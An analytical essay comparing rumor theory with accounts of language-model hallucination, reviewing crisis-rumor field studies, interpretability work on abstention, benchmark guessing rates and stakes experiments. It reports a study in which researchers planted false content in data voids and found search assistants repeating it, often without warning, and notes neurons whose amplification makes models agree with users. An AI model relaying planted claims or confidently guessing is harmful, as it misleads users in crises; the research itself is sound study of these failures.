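Studies of models' internal activity suggest that they often have some means of distinguishing known from unknown. Without it, better incentives would do little to reduce guessing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined two small Gemma 2 models from Google with sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into simpler features. They found some features that respond to familiar names of athletes, films, songs and cities, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activates a feature for familiar names, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activates one for unfamiliar names.

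Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of the features while the models answered questions. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made the smaller model decline nearly every question about unknown names, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the familiar-name feature had a weaker effect, but it led the model to invent details about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The features came from the pretrained model and still affected the chat version, so later training seems to have built on a distinction from pretraining.

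Recognizing a name is different from knowing the answer to a question about it, and a model may have the relevant signal without acting on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the gap between having the signal and acting on it in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. They used open questions with no definite answer, reading questions whose passage lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Just before the model produced its first word, they compared its strongest candidate to start an answer with its strongest candidate to start an abstention. The difference between the two matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

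This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every model and on every set of questions, but the models still leaned toward answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41% across models). Nguyen and colleagues traced the preference to a median of 5.2% of each model's components. A model processes text in a sequence of layers, and components that favored answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favored abstaining. On many unanswerable questions, the later components' effect was too weak to reverse the earlier preference for answering.

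Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised abstention on answerable questions, already too frequent at 32.0%, to 41.5%. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favored answering, the models mostly switched from abstaining to answering, which complicates the account in which early components promote answering and later ones suppress it. The removed components apparently also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

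A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B, which represents whether a question is answerable separately from its tendency to abstain. But these are all small models, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Their results explain how a model can answer despite a signal that it should not, but they do not explain every confabulation.

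### Comparing the terms

Ambiguity has the closest counterpart in language models. A fact that is missing from a model's training text, or appears there only once, resembles an event about which no news arrives. However, ambiguity in rumor theory describes the evidence available to a community, while sparse training text limits one model's record of that evidence. If a birthday is printed in a single obituary, anyone who finds the obituary can learn the date, but a model may be unable to recall it. The theorem does not cover conflicting reports because it assumes that all training text is true.

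Breaking news also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, because questions about this morning's flood do not come from the same distribution as text written last year. The theory still explains why a model without retrieval would guess about the flood, but the share of facts seen only once in training cannot predict how often. With retrieval, the relevant shortage is of information in the search results, and conflicting reports matter again.

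A question can also be ambiguous even when the evidence is clear. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has more than one answer because more than one film has that title. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared ambiguous questions like this one with questions about invented people and works. For each type, they found a direction in a small model's internal activity that promoted abstention. Pushing the activity along one type's direction also changed abstention on the other type, so the model seems to handle the two problems partly in the same way. A person who asks during a storm whether "the bridge" is open may face both problems at once, if the town has several bridges and nobody has inspected them.

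Importance matches less well with its obvious counterpart, the penalty for error (L), because the two have opposite effects. People spread more rumors about important subjects, whereas a well-adjusted model answers less often when L is higher. L is closer to the fear of hostility that, as Steele and colleagues suggest, discourages people from spreading important rumors. L also affects a model only if training or the question conveys it, so a person's alarm about a flood does not by itself change the model's answer.

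Importance does affect how many people ask. Suppose 10,000 people below a damaged dam and 2,000 people in the next county ask an assistant about it, and 30% of the answers are false. That makes 3,000 false answers below the dam and 600 in the next county. If better evidence cuts the error rate to 10%, the totals fall by 2,000 and 400. The number of false answers is the number of questions times the error rate, so it behaves much like R ~ i × a even though importance has no effect on the model. An analyst who counted only false answers could mistake this pattern for evidence that rumor psychology applies to models.

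The most natural counterpart to distrust in an assistant is how it weights its sources. An assistant that gives an official denial too little weight against several copies of a rumor could reach the same conclusion as a distrustful person, but its weighting need not reflect any opinion about the officials. The theory of Kalai and colleagues has no term for sources, so it cannot predict when this would happen.

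Anxiety has no clear counterpart in a model's single answer. Neither of the theory's two causes involves anything like dread or relief from it, though a user's anxiety may affect how they word a question. Nguyen and colleagues' models loosely resemble the very anxious people in Rosnow's findings, who repeat rumors whether or not they seem true. In both cases doubt does not control what is said, but the causes have nothing apparent in common.

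Social exchange is also absent when a model answers alone, though pressure from the user may be the nearest equivalent. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified a small set of neurons whose activity predicts hallucination. Amplifying them also made models more likely to accept false premises and misleading context, agree with users and follow harmful instructions. This is somewhat like the pressure on the last doubters in Shibutani's account, with a single user in place of the group. A later re-test, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination and affect it as a group. But it also found that they are only a sample from larger groups of related neurons, and that none worked across all three question sets it used, so it is too early to conclude that models have a dedicated mechanism for going along with people.

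### Whether the likeness is only verbal

A skeptic could say that the comparison is only a play on words, because anything that produces claims, whether a student, a weather model or a badly informed witness, will produce more false ones when it has less information. If rumor theory contributes only that observation, it adds nothing to the theory of Kalai and colleagues. Their own comparison also fits better. OpenAI likens models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns no marks, and such a student, like a model, works alone under a scoring rule and has no crowd to consult.

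This objection is largely right about how a model produces a single answer. Rumor theory has no equivalent of calibration or of facts seen only once in training, and the theory of Kalai and colleagues doesn't describe people pooling reports. The exam comparison explains most of what happened in the PGGB case.

But the two theories share more than vocabulary, because both explain false claims by the conditions under which they arise. Shibutani showed that honest people can produce false accounts, and Kalai and colleagues proved that a model trained on true text can produce false statements. Under both theories, investigators should therefore check what evidence was available before looking for bad motives or bad inputs. The formula also came from research on prediction, which makes a crowd and a lone guesser more alike than they seem.

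Rumor theory also covers two situations that the exam comparison leaves out. Early in a crisis, nobody may know the answer, whereas an exam has an answer key. Retrieval can also give an assistant conflicting reports of varying reliability, which exams do not give students. The comparison with rumor is therefore most useful for relayed falsehoods and events that are still unfolding, and least useful for a birthday the model invented.

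### Where the predictions differ

The likeness is worth testing only if the theories can disagree. The table sets out what each one implies when a single condition changes.

| Change | Rumor theories | Theory of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable evidence arrives | Fewer rumors, if people trust the source | Fewer false answers, if the evidence reaches the model |
| The subject matters more to people | More rumors while the evidence is unclear | More questions, but no higher error rate per answer |
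| Being wrong costs more | No change in the basic formula; less repetition if people fear looking bad | Fewer false answers, if training or the question conveys the cost |
| A documented fact is obscure and of little interest | Few rumors | Many false answers |
| Several versions of a claim arise | Versions converge as people talk | Independent guesses scatter |

Both theories predict that evidence helps, so the first row cannot distinguish them, and an experiment that only added or removed facts would not answer the skeptic's objection. The second row is much more useful. If a model gave more false answers to the same question when it concerned a matter of life and death, with the evidence and the stated penalty for error unchanged, the theory of guessing would need an extra term, and rumor theory could suggest one. If the error rate stayed the same or fell, importance in Allport and Postman's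 sense would not carry over to models.

The row on obscure facts favors the guessing theory. Few people would start a rumor about the birthday of a computer scientist they had never met. But DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when it was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

Those three dates also illustrate the last row. Separate guesses about a fact with no pattern are unlikely to match, whereas people who talk to one another tend to settle on one version. If several assistants give the same detailed falsehood, that is evidence of a shared source, either in their training text or in what they retrieved, rather than separate invention. It is not proof, because models trained on similar text may also assign the highest probability to the same wrong answer.

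## Field studies and surveys of people in crises

On January 15, 1934, an earthquake killed thousands of people in Nepal and the Indian province of Bihar. The psychologist Jamuna Prasad started collecting rumors in Patna. According to *Experiencing the Extraordinary and the Ordinary*, the introduction to a history of the disaster, Prasad interviewed people and listed observations and newspaper accounts. One rumor was that the water of the Ganges vanished during the earthquake and left bathers stuck in the sand. According to *Rumor*, Prasad thought that an unexplained change leaves people with a distracting sense of incompleteness, which they try to remove by filling in what is missing. *When social psychology became less social* (2002) argues that Prasad correctly identified the basic variables behind rumors, but that American researchers in the 1940s ignored the work and studied individuals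 instead of groups.

Prasad's material came from a single disaster, so it cannot show which feature of the disaster produced the rumors. The psychologist Leon Festinger later used it to support the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find inconsistent ideas uncomfortable and try to reconcile them. Festinger claimed that the rumors spread among people who had felt the shock but suffered no damage, and justified a fear that nothing around them explained. But Patna district recorded almost 150 deaths, many of the city's large old buildings lay in ruins, and both Prasad and eyewitnesses contradicted Festinger's account. *Three Essays on the Role of Social Media in Social Crises*, written some eighty years after the earthquake, repeats the mistake of placing the rumors only outside the stricken area.

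### Gaps in official news

Jones, Thompson and colleagues (2017) studied a lockdown at a major university during which officials sent no updates for 90 minutes. People created and retweeted the most rumors during that gap, according to a summary by UC Irvine, and the rumors coincided with more negative emotion in the community. The researchers also surveyed about 3,400 students who had been in the lockdown. Students who had seen more rumors reported more distress, and those who trusted social media for critical updates reported more acute stress.

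Shibutani's theory predicts this timing, but other explanations are possible. If the gap fell in the most frightening part of the lockdown, fear could have produced the rumors even without the silence. People also post more when alarmed. Suppose students sent 1,000 tweets in an ordinary period and 5,000 during the gap, and 10% were rumors both times. The number of rumors would rise from 100 to 500, even though each tweet was no more likely to be a rumor. The survey has a similar problem. Rumors may upset students, but upset students may also look for more information and find more rumors.

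In historical cases, a shortage of news usually coincides with other possible causes of rumors. After Pearl Harbor, the American government took three weeks to release an official statement, and Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, ‘Rumor Clinics’ Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip* connects the delay to a collapse in public confidence and a surge of rumors. It also blames the government's earlier mishandling of war news, so people may have been reacting to distrust as much as to silence. A study of students during the COVID-19 pandemic, *Discussing the Effect of Students' Crisis Awareness on Emotion*, reports rumors in rural areas with little information, especially at the beginning, when the disease was also newest.

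Distrust can persist even when official news arrives. After Hawaii's false missile alert, officials announced on Twitter that there was no missile. Some people could not tell whether to believe the correction, according to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*.

### Importance and anxiety

In the 1940s, residents of an American housing project heard a rumor that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Festinger and colleagues found that 62% of people with children aged one to five had heard it, compared with 28% of other residents. This fits the idea that rumors travel among people who care about the subject. But parents of small children also tend to know one another, so they might have heard any rumor sooner. In a second housing project, the researchers planted a rumor that one of the project's activities would get national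 publicity. It mostly reached people who had been prominent in that activity, who again were both the most interested and the best connected.

Rosnow and colleagues (1988) found that after a murder at a college, its students passed on almost twice as many rumors as students at a neighboring college. The two groups probably differed in how much the murder mattered to them, but they must also have differed in fear and in how many people they knew who were talking about it. The study did not measure importance separately.

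Importance may affect belief in rumors differently from how it affects their spread. Allport and Lepkin (1945) found that people were more likely to believe American wartime rumors about waste and special privileges if they thought rationing was unfair, if shortages had inconvenienced them, or if they had no close friends or relatives in combat zones. The war presumably mattered most to people with relatives at the front, but they were more skeptical of the rumors, so grievance explains the findings better than importance does.

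Oh, Agrawal and Rao (2013), in *Community Intelligence and Social Media Services*, compared several conditions at once, using tweets from the 2008 terrorist attack in Mumbai, Toyota's 2010 recalls and a 2012 shooting in Seattle. According to the version of the study in *Three Essays*, student coders read 3,500 tweets from each crisis and marked which were rumors and which had any of five features, including anxiety and personal involvement, such as hearing helicopters above one's house.

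The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds that a tweet was a rumor when the other features stayed the same. The odds are the probability that a tweet was a rumor divided by the probability that it was not. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Feature of the tweet | Mumbai | Toyota | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear source | 4.24 | 4.52 | 4.00 |
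| Personal involvement | 1.70 | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| Anxiety | 1.41 | 1.59* | 1.30 |
| Unclear content | 1.11* | 1.21* | 0.90* |
| Addressed to one person | 0.33 | 1.15* | 0.89* |

*Three Essays* treats these odds ratios as ratios of probabilities, so it overstates the effect when it concludes that a Mumbai tweet without a clear source was 4.237 times as likely to be a rumor. In the Mumbai data, a tweet with none of the five features had odds of 0.256 of being a rumor, which is a probability of 0.256/1.256, or about 20%. Without a clear source, the odds rise to 0.256 × 4.237 = 1.085 and the probability to 1.085/2.085, or about 52%, which is about 2.6 times as high. By the same calculation, anxiety raises the probability only from 20% to about 26%.

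A larger problem is that the study's definitions of a rumor and an unclear source overlap. Coders were to call a relevant tweet a rumor if it gave no person, source, context or known data as proof. They were to mark its source as unclear if it named no outside source or expressed distrust of one. A missing source therefore predicts rumor partly because the study defines rumor partly by it. The overlap is only partial, because coders still classed some tweets with clear sources as rumors, but it makes the top row of the table hard to use as evidence for the theory.

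The row for anxiety does not have this problem, and it conflicts with older work. According to *Three Essays*, Rosnow's 1991 meta-analysis found that anxiety was usually the strongest influence on rumor. The essay suggests that strangers on Twitter trust one another less than neighbors do and so care more about sources. Measurement could also explain the difference, because earlier researchers asked people how anxious they felt, while the coders could count only anxiety expressed in tweets. Rumors did not depend on openly expressed anxiety. The coders classed about a third of the tweets in each set as rumors, although anxiety appeared in 22% of the Mumbai tweets and 2% of the Toyota tweets.

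The result for unclear content does not test ambiguity as Allport and Postman meant it, although it looks like evidence against them. Ambiguity in their formula refers to the evidence available to everyone, so a tweet can be clear even when nobody understands the event it describes. Most of the tweets with unclear content were questions or expressions of doubt.

*The Effects of Personality Traits on Online Rumor Sharing*, a later survey of Chinese university students, again found a link with fear. Students who were more afraid of COVID-19 were more likely to share rumors online. The researchers recruited whichever students were easy to reach, so the result may not hold for other groups.

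### How people express doubt

People who pass on a rumor often signal that they are unsure of it. In *Could This Be True?*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues (2016) examined these signals in six Twitter rumors, three from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and three from the 2014 Sydney café siege. Three coders read every distinct tweet about each rumor.

The researchers sorted expressions of doubt into two broad groups, and a tweet could belong to both. Shields protect the writer if the claim turns out to be false, either by crediting someone else ("reports state", "apparently") or by weakening the claim ("possibly", "I think"). Milling, a term from the sociology of crowds, covers attempts to work out what happened, such as proposing a theory, challenging one or remarking that nobody knows. For every rumor, more than half of the doubtful tweets contained a shield. Across all six rumors, 60% of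 the doubtful tweets contained milling.

Many of the questions pushed the reader toward one answer rather than requesting information. These leading questions made up 34% of all doubtful tweets. Open questions never exceeded 10% for any rumor. Someone who asks whether the bombing was "another false flag" spreads the theory and can still disown it later. Starbird and colleagues suspect that people use this phrasing partly to avoid blame, a motive that resembles the fear of looking bad in Rosnow's theory.

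| Rumor | Outcome | Tweets expressing doubt | Tweets denying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man had planned to propose to a woman hurt or killed in Boston | False | 2% | 16% |
| US government agents carried out the Boston bombing | Conspiracy theory | 43% | 4% |
| A missing student was one of the Boston bombers | False | 12% | 16% |
| A Sydney hostage had telephoned a radio host | True | 23% | 1% |
| Police were raiding homes in the suburb of Lakemba | False | 11% | 61% |
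| The Sydney gunman was wearing explosives | False | 23% | 3% |

How much doubt people expressed was a poor indicator of whether a story was true. The sad story about the proposal was false, but people repeated it with almost no doubt. They expressed far more doubt about the true story about the hostage, probably because the radio host was known for spreading rumors.

Doubt was more useful as an early warning, since in most of the rumors it appeared before denials did. For several hours, a small number of people speculated that the missing student resembled a suspect in photographs released by the FBI. Of the first 780 tweets, 529 expressed doubt and only 18 were denials. At 2:50 a.m., someone wrote that the police scanner had identified the student. Twelve minutes later, people were posting about the rumor 653 times a minute. Only 13% of the tweets after the scanner claim expressed doubt.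 People had a reason to doubt the story less, since they believed the police had now confirmed it. But a person or an assistant searching Twitter at the peak would have found mostly confident statements and little of the earlier guesswork.

Tweets about the explosives rumor also came to express less doubt, without any such announcement. The rumor grew out of a journalist's accurate report that a witness had seen a man with a backpack enter the café. In the first hour or so, 61% of tweets about explosives expressed doubt, often with words like "likely". In a second wave a few hours later, about 10% did (38 of 378). News accounts did much of the spreading.

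The Lakemba rumor ended much more abruptly. Twenty police officers happened to be touring the local mosque during an induction day, which may be what people had seen. At 12:50 p.m., the Australian Federal Police tweeted that reports of search warrants there were incorrect. Users retweeted the message 475 times, and only 39 later tweets affirmed the rumor. The police were in a good position to refute it because the claim concerned their own actions.

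### Separate conversations about one rumor

Shibutani's account, in which people pool what they know and settle on one version, implies that they read and use one another's contributions. Krafft, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Centralized, Parallel, and Distributed Information Processing during Collective Sensemaking*, tested how far this happened with another false rumor from Boston, that a young girl had died while running the marathon in honor of the victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting. In fact, one of the dead was an eight-year-old boy who had been watching the race.

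The researchers labeled 4,826 tweets with six features, such as whether the child was a boy or was running for charity. Each combination of features counted as a separate thread, and there were 27. They then took the threads in order of first appearance and asked how each could have arisen:

- A thread with a feature that nobody had mentioned before was a mutation of an older thread.
- A thread that repeated only some of the features of an older one could be a deletion.
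- A thread that combined features from two or more older threads was a merger.

Mergers are the evidence that people were drawing on several conversations. Krafft and colleagues found between 10 and 17 mergers, depending on how they counted threads that could have been either deletions or mergers. But the merged threads were small. Threads that came from a single older thread, or from none, held 96% to 97% of the tweets, and three of them held most of those tweets. The main versions continued side by side even after people pointed out that the story was false.

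People who combined threads did not always get closer to the truth. One user mistook the correction about the boy for news of a second death, and wrote that a girl and a boy, both running for Sandy Hook, had died.

These results weaken the prediction that versions converge as people talk. Nearly everyone repeated one of a few versions, whereas independent guesses would have varied more, but copying explains this better than discussion does. The study is limited by its assumption that people invented each feature only once, so two people who thought of the same detail separately would look as if one had copied the other. It also covers only one rumor, and whoever started it probably knew it was false. People might have cooperated more if the rumor had begun as an attempt to explain something they really didn't understand.

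Message boards show discussion in more detail because participants reply to one another at length. Bordia and DiFonzo (2004) analyzed archived discussions of 14 internet rumors and sorted the statements into 14 types, including expressions of dread, questions and accounts of personal involvement. They wanted to track how discussion changes over a rumor's life as people deal with anxiety and uncertainty. They included only discussions with at least five statements over two or more days, which leaves out rumors that people dismissed at once. Such data can show how people examine a rumor that interests them, but not how often people examine the rumors they encounter.

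### When rumors become more accurate

Field studies have found that messages sometimes become more accurate as they spread. Theodore Caplow found this for many of the reports that American soldiers passed along informally in the South Pacific during the Second World War. In experiments where one person repeats a message to the next, the message generally gets shorter and less accurate.

*Rumor* gives several reasons why soldiers' rumors, apart from the numbers in them, did not become distorted. The soldiers were in danger and had good reason to check what they heard. Officials could deny false details, which then dropped out. Reports traveled along a small number of established paths, and people who proved unreliable tended to lose their place in them. A rumor could pass through the same network more than once, so soldiers had repeated chances to correct it.

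The rumor that Schachter and Burdick planted in a girls' school also stayed intact as it spread, although the girls invented new rumors alongside it. The planted rumor was false, so this result concerns how accurately people repeat a rumor, whereas Caplow's concerns whether rumors are true. Other rumors gain detail as they spread. After the murder of a 15-year-old girl in the United States, Peterson and Gist (1951) found that people believed the killer was a man who had employed her as a babysitter. They added stories about his absence from a party, his relationship with his wife and evidence that the police were supposedly hiding.

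More recent research on hurricanes is less encouraging. Jun Zhuang of the University at Buffalo used surveys and social media analysis to study crisis communication after Harvey and Irma struck the United States in 2017. *How Rumors Spread on Social Media During Weather Disasters* (Price, 2018) reports Zhuang's conclusion that the general public is not very good at telling truth from rumor. This does not necessarily contradict Caplow, because a network of individually poor judges can still filter out errors if its members remember who was wrong. Soldiers in a lasting unit learn whose reports to trust, while someone reading about a hurricane online may never see the same source twice.

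### Whether scarcity causes rumors

None of these studies shows that a shortage of news by itself causes rumors. Officials often say nothing because they do not know what is happening, and events that confuse officials are likely to be frightening and important as well. These conditions therefore appear together in a record of tweets and announcements.

Rumors can also limit official communication. During the Mumbai attack, callers flooded the police control room with false reports of explosions at leading hotels. According to *Three Essays*, this kind of overload keeps emergency teams from getting reliable information to the right people in time. A researcher who saw many rumors and few official updates might blame the rumors on the lack of updates, even though the rumors had helped cause it.

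The choice of cases adds a further bias because researchers usually study crises that produced memorable rumors. A town that waited calmly through a day without news leaves researchers little to collect, so nobody knows how often a shortage of news produces no rumors.

The Lakemba case comes closest to isolating the effect of news, because the rumor nearly stopped soon after one announcement while the siege continued. But the case had no comparison suburb with the same rumor and no denial, and a journalist had already reported that there were no raids. Rosnow's study of the murder had a comparison group, but its two colleges differed in much more than how much news they received. A convincing test would give similar groups different amounts of information about the same event and keep the danger, the stakes and their trust in the source equal. However, withholding flood warnings from half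 a town to run such a test would be unethical.

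## Experiments that vary missing evidence, stakes and tone for models

Researchers can withhold facts from a language model without endangering anyone, whereas withholding them from people in a flooded town would be unethical. They can leave a model without good sources, tell it the consequences of a wrong answer, or ask it the same question in a different tone. These changes roughly correspond to ambiguity, importance and anxiety in rumor theory. Some of the evidence comes from comparing different models instead of changing the conditions for one model, and this evidence is weaker because models differ in many ways at once.

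### Missing knowledge

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced the AA-Omniscience test to measure how much a model knows and what it does when it doesn't know. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, and each model answers each question once, in its own words.

The firm reports each model's accuracy and its guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate. The guessing rate covers only the questions that the model does not get right:

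guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines the other 300. Its accuracy is 60%. Its guessing rate is 25%, because it gave wrong answers to 100 of the 400 questions it didn't get right. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so this model scores 50 out of a possible 100.

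In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, even though only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

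If missing knowledge were the only cause of false answers, a model with more gaps in its knowledge would state more falsehoods. The table compares models on the same questions. The share of false answers is calculated from the other two columns, and the accuracy of Opus 5.5 is calculated from its guessing rate and its overall score of 48.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Guessing rate | False answers, as a share of all questions |
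|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | v1.1 | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Older set | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Older set | 63% | 51% | 19% |

On both sets, the models that knew more gave more false answers. On v1.1, Argon had the most gaps of the three models but stated about an eighth as many falsehoods as Opus 5.5. Missing knowledge alone cannot explain this. It determines how many chances a model has to invent something, but how often the model does so must depend on something else, such as its training or settings.

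Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the older set supports the same conclusion. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest guessing rate on it, at 1%. A small model can store few facts, so ignorance need not lead to guessing. However, a model can also get a low guessing rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

The exact rates should be read with some caution. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. Argon's rate was 15% on the older set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4% on the new one, so rates from the two sets are not comparable. Each model's guessing rate also covers only the questions that model failed, so the questions differ between models. Every model gets only one attempt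 at each question, so some errors may be what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, where the model would have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently. These problems are unlikely to fully explain a gap as wide as the one between 4% and 59%.

### Missing reliable sources

Web search can fill gaps in an assistant's memory only if reliable material exists online. A data void is a topic or search term with little or no such material. Data voids are common in the first hours of a crisis, when many people are searching and few facts are available.

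In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) constructed 56 data voids in business, health, law, politics and technology, and planted harmless false content in each. One false claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. The researchers then asked three assistants that search the web (ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) three versions of each question, which produced 504 responses.

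The planted content appeared in 156 responses, or 31%. In 144 of them, the assistant repeated the content and linked to its source. In 5 it repeated the content without a link, and in 7 it only gave the link. Of the 149 responses that repeated the content, 40 (26.8%) included a warning, sometimes as mild as "not yet confirmed". The other 109, about 22% of all responses, repeated an invented claim without any warning.

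Guerra and colleagues chose topics on which reliable material was missing and planted false material about them, so the 31% does not estimate how often assistants repeat falsehoods in ordinary use. In many of the other responses, the assistant's search may not have found the planted material. The figure also counts only responses that relayed this material, so a response left out of it could have been an admission of ignorance or something the assistant made up.

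Before planting false content, the researchers asked ChatGPT about each candidate topic. For most kinds of void, they kept a topic only if ChatGPT searched and reported finding little or nothing. After the planting, ChatGPT repeated the false content in 45 of its 168 responses. On these topics, ChatGPT had usually admitted it when it found no evidence, but it sometimes gave a false answer once a small amount of bad evidence was available. Because the researchers discarded the topics that failed the first check, the study doesn't show how often ChatGPT would have invented an answer in an empty void.

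The assistants acted more like someone who hears a single report from a stranger and passes it on than like the people in Shibutani's account, who pool what they know. The story was already written, so they did not need to pool information.

Planted content was most likely to appear for voids around breaking news, where the false claim concerned a real and recent event, such as the airshow. The odds were 3.57 times the average for the five kinds of void in the study, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 8.2. The odds were lowest, at 0.29 times the average, for loaded questions that took a conspiracy for granted. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search tools favor recent material and that loaded questions may trigger the assistants' safeguards, but they did not test either explanation.

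The study had no comparison group of well-covered topics, so it cannot show how much scarcity itself mattered. Only one of the 56 false claims concerned a story with heavy news coverage, the release of files about Jeffrey Epstein. One of the nine responses about it repeated the planted content, a low rate that would be expected if scarcity mattered. But the claim was also absurd, tying the files to a company that makes acrylic nails, which could also explain the low rate, and nine responses are too few to rely on. A proper comparison would plant the same kind of claim about one topic before and after reliable coverage appears. Guerra and colleagues point out that planting falsehoods about widely discussed subjects, such as the effectiveness of vaccines, raises ethical problems.

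### Stakes

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer whatever the subject, and the size of that deduction affects which model looks better. On the older set of questions, Gemini 4 Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra scored 43. With no deduction, Astra would win by 63 to 50. With a deduction of three points, Argon, the more cautious model, would win by about 28 to 6. Argon is probably the better choice for someone deciding whether to drive across a flooded road, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

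A model could in principle adapt to such differences and guess only when a mistake has a small penalty. Kalai and colleagues tested this with 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, including one about the years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all with default settings. In what they call an open rubric, the question comes with an explanation of how the examiner will score the answer.

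The models' instructions set the reward for abstaining at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points. These rewards create the same incentives as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. A small side test that stated the penalties directly suggested similar performance. All four models abstained more as the stakes rose, as the theory of guessing predicts when a model knows the penalty for an error.

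The four models did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the scoring made an answer worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. The scores alone don't show whether the models overestimated their chances or failed to act on a correct estimate.

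Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple consistency check to catch guesses. The model answers the question twice, independently, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the model abstains. The table shows average scores per question with a penalty of 1 point.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Not stated, with check | Penalty stated | Stated, with check |
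|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, as did the check, and every model did best with both. The check alone helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro more than the statement alone did. For the other two models, they helped about equally.

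At this penalty, a score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the scores also show how many errors the check removed. When the instructions did not mention scoring, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and about 44% wrong. With the check, it got 42% right and about 14% wrong. That is 7 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones. The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

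The check works because a model that knows a date will usually give the same date twice, while a model that is guessing will often give two different ones, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The same reasoning suggests that the check will fail when a model is drawn to the same wrong answer each time, because both attempts will agree. It should also be much less useful against relayed falsehoods, since an assistant that finds a planted page in a data void may well repeat the page's claim in both attempts. The check takes at least three steps, compared with one for an ordinary answer. Kalai and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and note that other methods may work better.

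Stated stakes also affected the models in the other direction. When the instructions said that wrong guesses would not be penalized, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. GPT-5-mini declined most questions when the scoring was not explained, but it became more accurate than o4-mini once both were given the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini had therefore declined some questions they could get right, so an abstention may reflect the instructions rather than a lack of knowledge.

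All of this concerns how much an error lowers the model's score. The experiment did not vary importance in Allport and Postman's sense, since every question was trivia. A test of importance would need pairs of questions with the same evidence and no scoring rule. For example, a quiz writer and a driver about to evacuate might both ask how much weight the same bridge can hold. More false answers to the driver would fit rumor theory, while fewer would suggest that the model was responding to signs in the context that a mistake could kill someone.

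Such a test would also be closer to real use, where an assistant normally has to judge the stakes for itself. Kalai and colleagues suggest that examiners could measure this ability by setting a suitable penalty for each question and hiding it from the model, although the harm from different mistakes is hard to compare.

### Tone and the user's stance

Guerra and colleagues wrote each question in three versions because people who have heard a rumor may ask about it eagerly, doubtfully or neutrally. The neutral version only asked about the claim. The excited version added a phrase such as "This sounds intriguing", and the skeptical version added a phrase such as "I have some doubts about".

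Tone had no significant effect on whether the planted content appeared. The table combines the three assistants' responses, 168 for each tone. Its last column is the product of the other two results, excluding the few responses that only listed a link.

| Tone | Planted content appeared | Warning, where the response repeated the content | Content repeated with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 57 (34%) | 14 of 55 (25%) | 41 (24%) |
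| Neutral | 52 (31%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 42 (25%) |
| Skeptical | 47 (28%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 26 (15%) |

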